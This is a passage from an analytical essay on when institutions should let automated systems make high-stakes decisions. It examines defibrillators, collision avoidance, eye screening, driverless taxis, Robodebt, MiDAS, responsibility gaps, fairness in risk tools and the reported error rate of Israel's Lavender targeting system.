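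The successful reviewers were good at the task themselves, like the bird-spotters who outperformed the AI before they worked with it, and they had relevant information that the machine lacked. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions improved radiologists' average accuracy only when the radiologists also had contextual information. By this standard, a physician in Utah who sees only what the AI has gathered is badly placed to catch its errors, however competent she is. Practice also seems to matter. Airlines train pilots in how automatic systems fail and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally so that they can still do it when necessary.

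An institution can test whether its own reviewers meet these conditions. A hospital could mix old cases with known outcomes into a doctor's queue, including some the machine got wrong, and count how many of the machine's right and wrong decisions she reverses. A court cannot do this for defendants it detained, but it can randomise whether judges see the recommendation. Dane County did this and found no significant change in the judge's errors. Such tests are consistent with Green's position that agencies should produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm, rather than assume that it does.

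Test results would also give an institution reason to treat its reviewers differently from one another. Where most reviewers make decisions worse and only a few improve them, Angelova and colleagues suggest limiting the discretion of the weakest. With estimates as noisy as theirs, a court would need years of cases before it could fairly decide which judges may override the algorithm. They also suggest giving judges regular feedback on the people they released, and adding to the algorithm the facts that the better judges use. If adding those facts improved the algorithm, the court would have to measure its judges again, because those who beat the old version by using information it lacked might not beat the new one.

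## High-stakes decisions already made without a person

If reviewers make a system's decisions worse, an institution can improve the review or drop it. Dropping it would have precedent, since several automated systems already make decisions that can kill, injure or impoverish people, and nobody approves each decision first. These systems are the most direct test of the claim that only people can decide when the facts are incomplete. One system that decides well would refute that claim as a general rule, but it would not show that the next system will also decide well.

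### Defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a portable device that a bystander can use on someone who has collapsed and is not breathing normally. The bystander sticks two pads to the person's chest, and the device analyses the heart's electrical signal. A shock may restore a normal rhythm in ventricular fibrillation, when the heart quivers instead of pumping, but it will not help in asystole, when the heart has no electrical activity. Shocking a heart that is beating normally can cause a dangerous rhythm. Most bystanders cannot tell these conditions apart, and the device has only a few seconds of signal to analyse.

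Philips, which makes automated external defibrillators (AEDs), describes an algorithm with separate parts for checking the contact between pads and skin, detecting interference, and recognising dangerous heart rhythms (Philips, 2017). Its output is a decision to shock or not. On many models, a bystander has to press a button to deliver the shock and so can withhold it, but the button does nothing unless the device has found a rhythm that calls for a shock.

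The American Heart Association published performance criteria for both kinds of error in 1997. National and international standards also use them, according to *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs*. The table gives the criteria and one model's results, from Innolitics' *Philips HeartStart FR3 Defibrillator*.

| Rhythm | Right decision | Required share of right decisions | Result |
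|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Over 90% | 98.7% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast, dangerous rhythm) | Shock | Over 75% | 78% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 100% |
| Asystole | No shock | Over 95% | 100% |
| Other rhythms that do not need a shock | No shock | Over 95% | 100% |

The standard allows many more missed shocks than needless ones, even though untreated fibrillation kills. The device can still deliver a missed shock later, because it analyses the rhythm again every few minutes while the bystander continues chest compressions, but a needless shock cannot be undone. The requirement may also be lower for ventricular tachycardia because some people with that rhythm still have a pulse and do not need a shock immediately.

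A result of 100% is stronger evidence the more recordings the manufacturer tested. A manual for another Philips model lists 300 recordings of normal rhythm. By the 3/n rule, a device that made no mistakes on 300 recordings could still shock up to 1% of normal hearts. Stored recordings may also be cleaner than the signal from someone lying on a pavement. But AEDs store each rhythm they analyse and what they did in response, so researchers can check the devices' decisions afterwards. In *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001), a paramedic and a physician independently reviewed the records downloaded after every cardiac arrest over three years.

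If an AED fails because of a defect, the manufacturer can be liable. American states generally protect bystanders who use one in good faith.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate of mid-air collisions between airliners at about one per 100 million flight hours. If air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart, the last safeguard is a system called TCAS, which issues instructions to climb or descend. It has to select an instruction, or stay silent, without exact information about where the aircraft are or what they will do next. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, list noisy sensors and differences in how pilots behave among the main difficulties.

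Engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand over many years, and Kochenderfer (2010) reports that nobody could still explain the reasons for some of them. The system is safe, but James Kuchar told Scientific American that it tends to give false alarms when aircraft fly close together (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, *Can AI replace air traffic controllers*, 2025). Its successor, ACAS X, instead chooses the action with the lowest expected penalty. Designers model how aircraft are likely to move, then set a penalty for a collision and a much smaller one for an alert. A computer uses dynamic programming to calculate the expected penalty of each action in each situation, working backwards from the moment when the aircraft would be closest.

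In an invented example, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 units and an alert carries a penalty of 10. Two aircraft will be closest in 40 seconds, with a 0.5% chance of colliding if neither changes course. Alerting the pilots now would reduce that chance to 0.01%. If the system waits ten seconds for more measurements, there is a 90% chance the new data will show that the aircraft will miss each other. Otherwise the data will show a 5% chance of a collision, which an alert at that point would reduce to 0.05%.

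| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0.5% × 10,000 | 50 |
| Alert now | 10 + 0.01% × 10,000 | 11 |
| Wait, then alert if necessary | 10% × (10 + 0.05% × 10,000) | 1.5 |

The system should wait. But if a late alert left the pilots so little time that the chance of a collision was still 2%, the expected loss from waiting would be 10% × (10 + 200) = 21, and the system should alert them now.

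The system also has to allow for uncertainty about where the other aircraft is. If that aircraft is 80% likely to be above and 20% likely to be below, the system rates how bad climbing or descending would be in each case, then weights those ratings by the probabilities.

The penalty for issuing an alert matters because most encounters would end safely without one. Without this penalty, the system would alert whenever there was any chance of a collision, and pilots might stop taking alerts seriously. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the designers first optimised ACAS X for more safety and fewer alerts, then adjusted it to suit normal flying as well. Early prototype tests measured both nuisance alerts and collision risk, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

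Real flights cannot show in advance whether ACAS X works. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate above one collision per 100 million flight hours would take 300 million hours without a collision. The developers therefore ran the system through millions of simulated near misses. Simulations can cover rare situations, but their results depend on the designers' model of how pilots and aircraft behave. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World* (2022), Kochenderfer argues that computers reason better than people about very unlikely events, but warns that using such systems without proper validation can lead to deaths.

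The American aviation regulator approved ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, and the International Civil Aviation Organization ratified it in November 2022, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. ACAS Xa selects one action and shows it to the pilot, who carries it out, as the computing centre MGHPCC explains. The pilot remains responsible for the flight but has only seconds to respond and no better information about the other aircraft. Because a pilot still carries out the action, ACAS Xa is weaker evidence for full automation than the AED. The designers also made ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft, which have no pilot on board to take its advice.

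### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye long before a person notices loss of sight. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to screen photographs of the eye for this damage without a clinician interpreting them. The system infers whether the patient has more than mild disease, and either refers them to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

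*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared its results with those of an expert reading centre that had more detailed images. The system's sensitivity was 87.2%, against a required minimum of 85%, and its specificity was 90.7%, against a minimum of 82.5%. It could give a result for 96.1% of patients. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, but the researchers had set the required levels in advance.

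About 24% of the participants had the disease. At that rate, screening 1,000 people would find 209 of the 240 who were ill, miss 31, and send 71 healthy people to a specialist. Three-quarters of the referrals would be correct, compared with only about half in a clinic where 10% of patients had the disease.

The system makes the screening decision alone, but after a positive result, a specialist examines the patient and decides on treatment, including any eye surgery. A false positive therefore usually leads to an unnecessary appointment and some worry. A false negative is more serious because nobody checks it, and the patient may go without treatment until the next screening, or for longer if she does not come back. The company has said that it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as intended.

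### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi can take far more actions than an AED. It continually chooses how to steer, brake and accelerate without knowing what other road users will do or whether a parked van is hiding a pedestrian. Nobody drives it, though remote staff can advise it in unusual situations.

The latest large comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crash rates with the company's estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

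| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it varies by city and type of crash. Injury crashes were 90% lower in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% lower, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% lower.

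Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it counts crashes from reports that American law requires it to file, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed article by Waymo researchers, describes the method and covers the first 56.7 million miles.

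Police never hear about some human crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

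The comparison is with drivers on average, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones, so it does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo explains that nobody has good figures for how many miles such drivers cover. The human figures also exclude freeways, and the cities involved have little snow. The adjustment for where the cars drive does not account for the time of day.

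There is much less evidence on deaths alone. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. But American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles, so only a few deaths would be expected over this distance, too few for a precise comparison. Crash figures also omit cases where a car blocks an ambulance without touching it.

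When a driverless car causes a crash, responsibility falls mainly on the company because there is no driver to blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate and take action if it suspects that crash reports are inconsistent.

### Robodebt

In Australia, the amount a person receives in some social security benefits depends on their earnings each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had under-reported their earnings. The government did not know how much each person had earned in each fortnight, because the tax office's records gave only annual totals. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the system spread a person's annual earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the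 average was higher, the department asked for an explanation. Anyone who did not disprove the discrepancy received a demand for repayment.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she has no earnings while on benefits. Her annual earnings are A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would therefore treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits.

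The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* describes the case of Deanna Amato, who had worked full-time for six months before becoming a student and claiming a student benefit. The robodebt system averaged her earnings over the whole financial year. She brought a test case in 2019, and the government admitted that the method was unlawful.

Under the scheme, the Commonwealth asserted at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). These figures do not give an error rate, because a debt based only on averaging was unlawful even if the person had been overpaid. Some of the 433,000 may therefore have owed money. The Royal Commission into the scheme found that the results were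 frequently inaccurate but gave no percentage.

The department in charge of social security policy had identified the scheme's main flaw before it began, advising that using averages in this way was unlawful. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled that department while the proposal was being prepared.

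By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and in January 2017 the department paused it to fix problems with how it treated recipients. The scheme resumed after the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found in April that it was operating within the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The Commission cleared four other people. It did not refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

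A tribunal that hears appeals about benefits also rejected income averaging many times, but the scheme continued. Someone could win an appeal against a debt, and the department could still use the same method on the next person. One reason may be that important decisions did not always reach senior officials. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies set up a system for bringing such decisions to their attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

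In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of the averaging were unlawful, and in November the government stopped raising debts from averaging alone. It later cancelled the debts and repaid the money. In 2021 the judge approving the first settlement saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. More evidence then emerged from the Royal Commission. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), another judge called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" and approved a further A$475 million in compensation.

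### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which it used between October 2013 and August 2015 to identify people who had claimed benefits fraudulently and to impose penalties. The system had to determine both whether someone had been overpaid and whether they had been dishonest, and earnings records alone cannot show dishonesty.

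The official error figures cover different groups of cases:

| Cases | Result | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings that people appealed | 92% not upheld | February 2016 |
| Findings the computer made alone, in a state review | 93% wrong | December 2016 |
| Findings involving some staff, in the part reviewed by May 2017 | 47.5% reversed | May 2017 |

The 92% figure comes from the state auditor, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). On its own, it would be poor evidence about the other cases, because people who have done nothing wrong may be more likely to appeal. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state's later review, which did not depend on who had appealed, found a similar rate. The agency reviewed more than 20,000 fully automated cases that year.

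The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for reversals in cases involving staff. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a three-month quarter and inferred that the person had worked during weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice, and the agency then reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many did not. Without these reversals, the reversal rate would be about 13% instead of 47.5%. Some of those claimants may have committed fraud that nobody could prove. But the agency had to support its accusations of fraud, so it was right to count the unsupported findings as mistakes.

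Thousands of findings were wrong even though staff were involved. The lower reversal rate might mean that staff caught some of the computer's errors, but the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so the difference may be due to the kinds of cases in each group.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, before any of these figures appeared but almost two years after the system started running. It probably took that long partly because people did not know they needed to appeal, and an agency that receives few appeals may conclude that its findings are sound. In April 2016 the auditor found that the agency had failed to give proper notice to people accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. The agency had to reverse findings and refund money it had collected, and Michigan Advance reports that it has since replaced the system.

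### Which conditions matter

These six cases show that an institution can delegate some dangerous decisions to automated systems when information is incomplete. They also show that such a system can repeat a simple mistake for years. The table compares the conditions in which each system works or worked.

| | Time available | Actions | Feedback | Can the harm be undone? | Testing | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
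| AED | Seconds | Shock or not | Stored rhythms | Not a needless shock | Recorded rhythms, then field reviews | None |
| ACAS X | Seconds | A few manoeuvres or silence | Alerts common, collisions very rare | No | Mostly simulation | Pilot may ignore it |
| Eye screening | Weeks | Refer or rescreen | Good for positives, poor for negatives | Usually, if found in time | Trial in ordinary clinics | Specialist sees positives |
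| Driverless taxis | Less than a second | Many | Reported crashes | Not injuries or deaths | Crash rates in the same cities | Only afterwards |
| Robodebt | Months | Demand money or not | Tribunal rulings, with little effect | Money yes, suffering no | Pilot did not prevent the error | Recipient had to disprove the debt |
| MiDAS | Weeks | Find fraud or not | Weak, because of poor notice | Partly | Error rates published only after use | Inadequate notice |

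Speed is a good reason to use a machine when no competent person can act in time, as with an automated external defibrillator. But urgency does not explain which systems work well. Eye screening works well and is not urgent, and the decisions that went wrong in Australia and Michigan were not urgent either. The agencies there had time to ask employers for weekly figures before accusing anyone.

The number of possible actions does not explain the results either. Robodebt and MiDAS chose between two actions, as an AED does, while a driverless taxi chooses among many. A system with few actions is probably easier to test, but it can still choose wrongly if it has the facts wrong.

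Reversibility did not prevent the worst failures here, which involved money that a government could return, whereas the AED can do harm that nobody can undo. Perhaps people test systems more carefully when a mistake could kill someone. Officials may also tolerate more errors if they expect to correct them later, even though a person wrongly accused of fraud may lose their savings or home in the meantime. The Federal Court heard of many documented deaths connected to Robodebt.

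The cases most strongly support testing a system on the people it will be used on. Robodebt's income averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits have irregular work or have just lost a job. Checking the results against a few hundred people's payslips would have exposed the problem before anyone received a demand. Robodebt began with a pilot, so running a trial is not enough. The trial has to check whether the system's decisions are correct, as the eye-screening trial did, and not only measure how much money the system brings in.

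Feedback and appeals help only if someone has to act on them. Robodebt's officials had legal advice, press reports and tribunal rulings, but the scheme continued. An AED works well without appeals because its accuracy was established in advance, and an unconscious patient could not appeal anyway. A benefit recipient may have payslips that would correct the machine's mistake, so an appeal could work well if the agency gave proper notice and did not treat silence as proof that the machine was right. The Royal Commission recommended clear routes to review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, and access to the algorithms for independent experts.

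However, six well-known cases cannot show how much each condition matters. The successful systems had to pass tests before wide use, so the comparison leaves out worse versions. The systems also differ in who bears the consequences of errors. A company whose AED or taxi injures people can lose customers and face lawsuits. In Australia, the government collected the money while the people it wrongly accused bore most of the harm. Under the threshold formula, an agency that gives no weight to a false accusation will act on the slightest suspicion. Better testing might not have helped if officials had little reason to care about the result. The four successful systems are also designed to prevent injuries, or at least to avoid causing them, so they are poor guides to whether a machine should be allowed to decide to use lethal force.

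The two failures also cannot show that people would have done better. A clerk who averaged earnings in the same way would have made the same mistakes, though probably fewer of them, because a clerk handles fewer cases. An agency could compare its staff and the system fairly by giving both the same past claims and checking their decisions against employers' weekly records, without sending anyone a demand.

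## Whether a lower error rate is enough

An agency that compared its staff with its system on the same past claims might find that the system made fewer mistakes. The argument for delegation would then depend on its remaining premise, that an institution should use the process with the lowest expected loss. One of the two court officials in the earlier example rejects that premise. She wants somebody who can answer for each decision, even though the judges make 130 errors in every 1,000 cases and the tool would make 100.

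She may mean that a wrong decision is worse when a machine makes it. If so, she can give the tool's errors more weight. Since the tool makes 100 errors and the judges make 130, the court should adopt the tool unless she counts a machine's error as more than 1.3 times as bad as a judge's. Or she may mean that defendants have a right to a human decision, which the court must respect even if the tool would make only ten errors. No measurement could then change her mind, but she would have to explain why the right matters more than preventing 120 wrong decisions.

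### Who answers for a machine's mistakes

When a machine causes harm, people usually blame its maker or its operator because they control what it does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that it is unfair to hold either of them responsible when the machine learns from experience and they cannot predict what it will do. On this view, society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

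The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022), Sparrow thought armies should not use such weapons, because fighting with machines that bear no responsibility would violate the principles of just war. Punishing the machine could not fill the responsibility gap, because the machine does not suffer and punishment would not improve its behaviour.

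A known error rate weakens the argument that people are not responsible for errors they could not predict. A hospital that adopts a tool with a 2% error rate can expect about 20 errors in every 1,000 patients, though it cannot predict which patients will be affected. The managers who choose the tool knowingly accept those errors. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog similarly argues that people who deploy a weapon they know will commit war crimes are responsible for those crimes, even if they cannot foresee each one. According to the post, a responsibility gap is most plausible when the people who deploy the weapon do not know that it could commit such crimes.

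On this view, the hard cases are those in which the measured error rate does not hold where the system is used. A hospital may buy a sepsis model that another hospital has tested and find that it works badly on its own patients. The managers may still be to blame, because they could have tested it on those patients first.

Other philosophers also think that people remain responsible. Sven Nyholm compares a machine's user to a manager, who can be responsible for what her staff do without controlling their every action. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the problem is too many responsible people, not too few. Daniel Tigard argues that either someone is responsible for the outcome, and there is no responsibility gap, or nobody is, and it was a mistake to demand a culprit. The second possibility is less comforting. A family whose daughter died after a machine's error may want an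 explanation, compensation and a promise that the hospital will change, and none of these requires a culprit.

A European Commission report that Danaher describes lists three things that could be missing when an automated system causes harm: someone to account for it publicly, someone to blame and someone to pay. It also raises the concerns that, in future, nobody will have a duty to prevent harm and nobody will develop the habit of taking responsibility. An institution can meet some of these needs without meeting the others. For example, the maker of the eye-screening system LumineticsCore accepts liability for the diagnoses, so a patient the system wrongly clears has someone to claim compensation from.

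Finding someone to blame is harder. If managers tested a tool carefully and chose it because it made fewer mistakes than their doctors, it seems unfair to blame them for one of its mistakes. But it seems just as unfair to blame a judge who makes a sound decision to release a man who then commits a robbery. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect the dispute to a much older one about how important resentment and similar attitudes are to responsibility. Someone who thinks these attitudes are essential will find a machine's error more troubling than someone who cares mainly about compensation and prevention.

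Institutions can also respond by naming a person as the decider. Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that this may create a "moral crumple zone", in which a person near the machine absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In her example, as Danaher reports it, the user of an autonomous driving system gets the blame for an accident, despite usually having had no say in how the system works.

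Suppose a hospital doctor has to approve 200 of a system's recommendations a day, and 2% of them are wrong. If she catches three of the four errors, she still approves about one wrong recommendation every day. A policy that holds her responsible for everything she signs blames her for all of these, even though managers decided how many recommendations she had to review and what information she saw. It would be fairer to blame her only for errors that a careful doctor would have caught in the same conditions. If the conditions are so poor that hardly anyone would catch the errors, removing her from the process might make responsibility clearer, because patients could see that the hospital had made the decision.

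### Choices that wrong someone either way

Danaher goes further and argues that people should welcome some responsibility gaps. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other. A doctor who has time to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, has a duty to both and will fail one of them whichever she chooses.

Danaher uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's comparison of conflicting beliefs and conflicting desires. A man who believes he married on a Friday will drop the belief when a calendar shows that the date was a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and chooses Aruba, he may still regret missing New York. Williams thought moral conflicts were like conflicting desires, because the duty that a person could not meet does not disappear. Danaher, who also draws on Lisa Tessman's work, argues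 that such conflicts are common because people have many values that do not reduce to a single scale and because no person can simply replace another.

If he is right, the premise about expected loss has a problem that better data cannot fix. The threshold formula works only if both harms are measured in the same unit. A hospital choosing between funding cancer drugs and mental health care can still give each a number, but doing so may hide a disagreement that no calculation has resolved.

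Danaher says people deal with tragic choices by pretending there is no conflict, handing the choice to somebody else, or deciding and living with the consequences. He thinks all three have drawbacks. People who decide may suffer guilt and unfair blame, while those who hand the choice to other people pass the burden on, as Facebook does when it employs moderators to look at traumatic material. He assumes that a machine, at least with present technology, does not suffer from having to choose. Handing it the choice therefore relieves people without distressing anyone else, provided they also stop looking for someone to hold responsible. Danaher limits this argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may get worse at making moral decisions themselves.

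Tossing a coin would also relieve people of the choice. Danaher agrees that drawing lots is sensible when claims are equal, as when three sailors share a raft that can carry only two. He thinks a machine is more useful when claims differ and somebody has to weigh them, as in dividing money between hospitals.

Ezio Di Nucci objects that nobody can get rid of responsibility in this way. Hospital managers who divide a budget themselves are responsible for the result. Letting a machine divide it is also their decision, so it is hard to see why they should be less responsible. Danaher replies with two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field. They are responsible for going to the arbitrator but not for where he draws the line. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the arbitrator can explain his decision and answer for it. The responsibility the farmers give up passes to him, whereas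 in Danaher's proposal it passes to nobody. Danaher accepts this because he thinks it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice.

The objection that should worry institutions most is that delegation can let them evade responsibility. Alan Rubel and colleagues describe "agency laundering", in which someone hides their part in an outcome by delegating the decision. They cite Facebook, whose automated system let advertisers target antisemitic categories. The company pointed to the system's complexity, although it controlled the system and profited from the advertisements. Danaher answers that nobody evades anything important if the choice was truly tragic, but he concedes that dishonest institutions could call a choice tragic to avoid blame. He wants institutions to discuss openly whether a choice is tragic before they delegate it. He also suggests social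 insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm without finding anyone liable.

These safeguards rely on an institution to be honest about a choice it would rather not make. It helps to ask whether more information would have settled the matter. A payslip would have shown what a benefit recipient in the Robodebt scheme had earned, so the false debts were plain errors and the government could not use Danaher's excuse. But no further test would tell the doctor which of her two patients to save. Most of the errors counted in an error rate are like the false debts. Tragic choices are more likely to arise in deciding how to weigh one kind of error against another, such as how many needless detentions to accept to prevent one crime. Delegating to a machine spares the judge that decision, but a committee still has to make it before the machine can run.

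Danaher suggests that a system could get around this by learning to combine the competing considerations without showing how it weighs them. That might reduce the committee's distress, but a patient who lost out could never learn why.

### A hearing and reasons

A defendant may accept that a tool is more accurate than the judge and still want the judge, because she wants someone to listen to her and explain the decision. A hearing can improve accuracy, since she may know something that isn't in her file. If that were its only purpose, a court could drop the hearing once a system was more accurate without it. But she may also think that the court owes her a reason and a chance to dispute the case against her before it jails her. If the court tells her that people with her record often miss court, she may still want to know why a fact about other people justifies jailing her.

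Judges generalise from other people too, since nobody can judge a stranger's future without comparing him with others. Real hearings do not always give defendants what they want either. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided before the hearing began. Judges may also give reasons that do not match how they decide, whereas the designers of a simple points-based tool can state exactly how it produced a score. But a list of points only describes the calculation, and somebody still has to defend the choice of factors to the person in jail because of them.

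The harder reply comes from the people the less accurate process would harm. A defendant has a 13% chance of a wrong decision from the judges and a 10% chance from the tool. If every error were a needless detention of 60 days, defendants would spend an average of 1.8 more days in jail with the judges than with the tool. Many defendants might think a proper hearing was worth the extra time. If the judges were wrong 40% of the time, the difference would be 18 days, and far fewer would agree.

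An average of 1.8 extra days per defendant means that 30 more people in every 1,000 serve 60 days each, while the rest serve no extra time. No one can identify those 30 people, so they never appear in court to complain that the judges were too inaccurate. Errors can also harm people who get nothing from the hearing, as when the judges' extra mistakes are releases that lead to assaults. The defendants' willingness to accept more errors in exchange for a hearing cannot justify harm to other people.

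These claims conflict less if the court holds hearings only for people whom the tool would detain, who were 150 of the 1,000 people in the earlier example. The others would go home without a hearing, and few would object. The judge's reversals might still add errors overall, as human review often does. If the 150 hearings lead to two or three extra errors, a court could reasonably accept them in order to treat people properly. If the hearings lead to 50 extra errors, the people harmed by those errors have the stronger complaint.

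### Who bears the errors

A tool that makes fewer errors than the judges will still make some errors that they would not. Suppose the judges would wrongly detain 130 people and the tool 100, with 40 people in both groups. Switching to the tool would spare 90 people and harm 60 whom the judges would have released. Those 60 would have a complaint even though the total fell by 30, but the other 90 would have the same complaint if the court kept the judges. Sparing more people than are harmed is a good reason to switch, but it is less convincing if nearly all of the 60 belong to one ethnic group that already has reason to distrust the court.

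The best-known dispute of this kind is about the risk tool COMPAS. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that it produced more false positives for black defendants than for white ones. The tool's makers and several groups of academics responded, and the debate led to a mathematical result. Danaher explains that there are several reasonable standards of fairness, and that no system can generally meet all of them at once.

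In a hypothetical example, a tool gives each defendant in two groups a high or low risk score, and the court detains everyone with a high score. In both groups, 60% of people with high scores and 10% of those with low scores would offend if released, so a given score indicates the same risk in either group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would offend if released | 400 | 200 |
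| High scores | 600 | 200 |
| High scores who would not offend | 240 | 80 |
| Share of non-offenders the court detains | 40% | 10% |
| Share of offenders the court releases | 10% | 40% |

Among people who would not offend, those in Group A are four times as likely to go to jail as those in Group B. The tool is equally well calibrated for both groups, and the difference comes from their different rates of offending. The court could detain fewer people from Group A, but it would then release some of them while jailing people from Group B with the same score. Only a perfect tool or equal rates of offending would remove this conflict. Courts also can't see the true rates, only arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

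Expected loss alone does not settle which standard the court should use, because it adds up the errors without regard to who suffers them. This is a good objection, but it applies to judges as well. Jon Kleinberg and others have argued that algorithms have an advantage because their designers have to make the trade-off between total harm and its distribution explicit, while a judge can make it without anyone noticing. The two aims also sometimes conflict less than they seem to. In the New York simulations, an algorithm could reduce both crime and racial disparities.

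### Lavender and the 10% figure

In lethal targeting, a false positive kills someone, and no appeal can undo that. The most detailed public account of an error rate in this setting comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that a system called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. About two weeks into the war, officers checked a random sample of several hundred suspects and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the system for general use. From then on, the officers said, they only had to check that the target was a man before bombing the home of a suspected junior militant. One said he spent about 20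 seconds on each target.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike. By contrast, Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) records that Lavender has been labelled a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to them. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military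 used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Even if the officers are right about the 10% error rate, it describes only part of the harm. It is an estimate, based on a sample, of the share of marked people who were not affiliated with Hamas. If the sample contained 300 people, the true share could have been between about 7% and 14%, or 2,600 to 5,100 of the 37,000 people marked.

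The error rate also depended on the threshold. One officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, so a 10% error rate measured at one threshold would probably be too low for a lower one. The definition of a militant was uncertain too. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. If the officers who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker marked by Lavender as a correct result.

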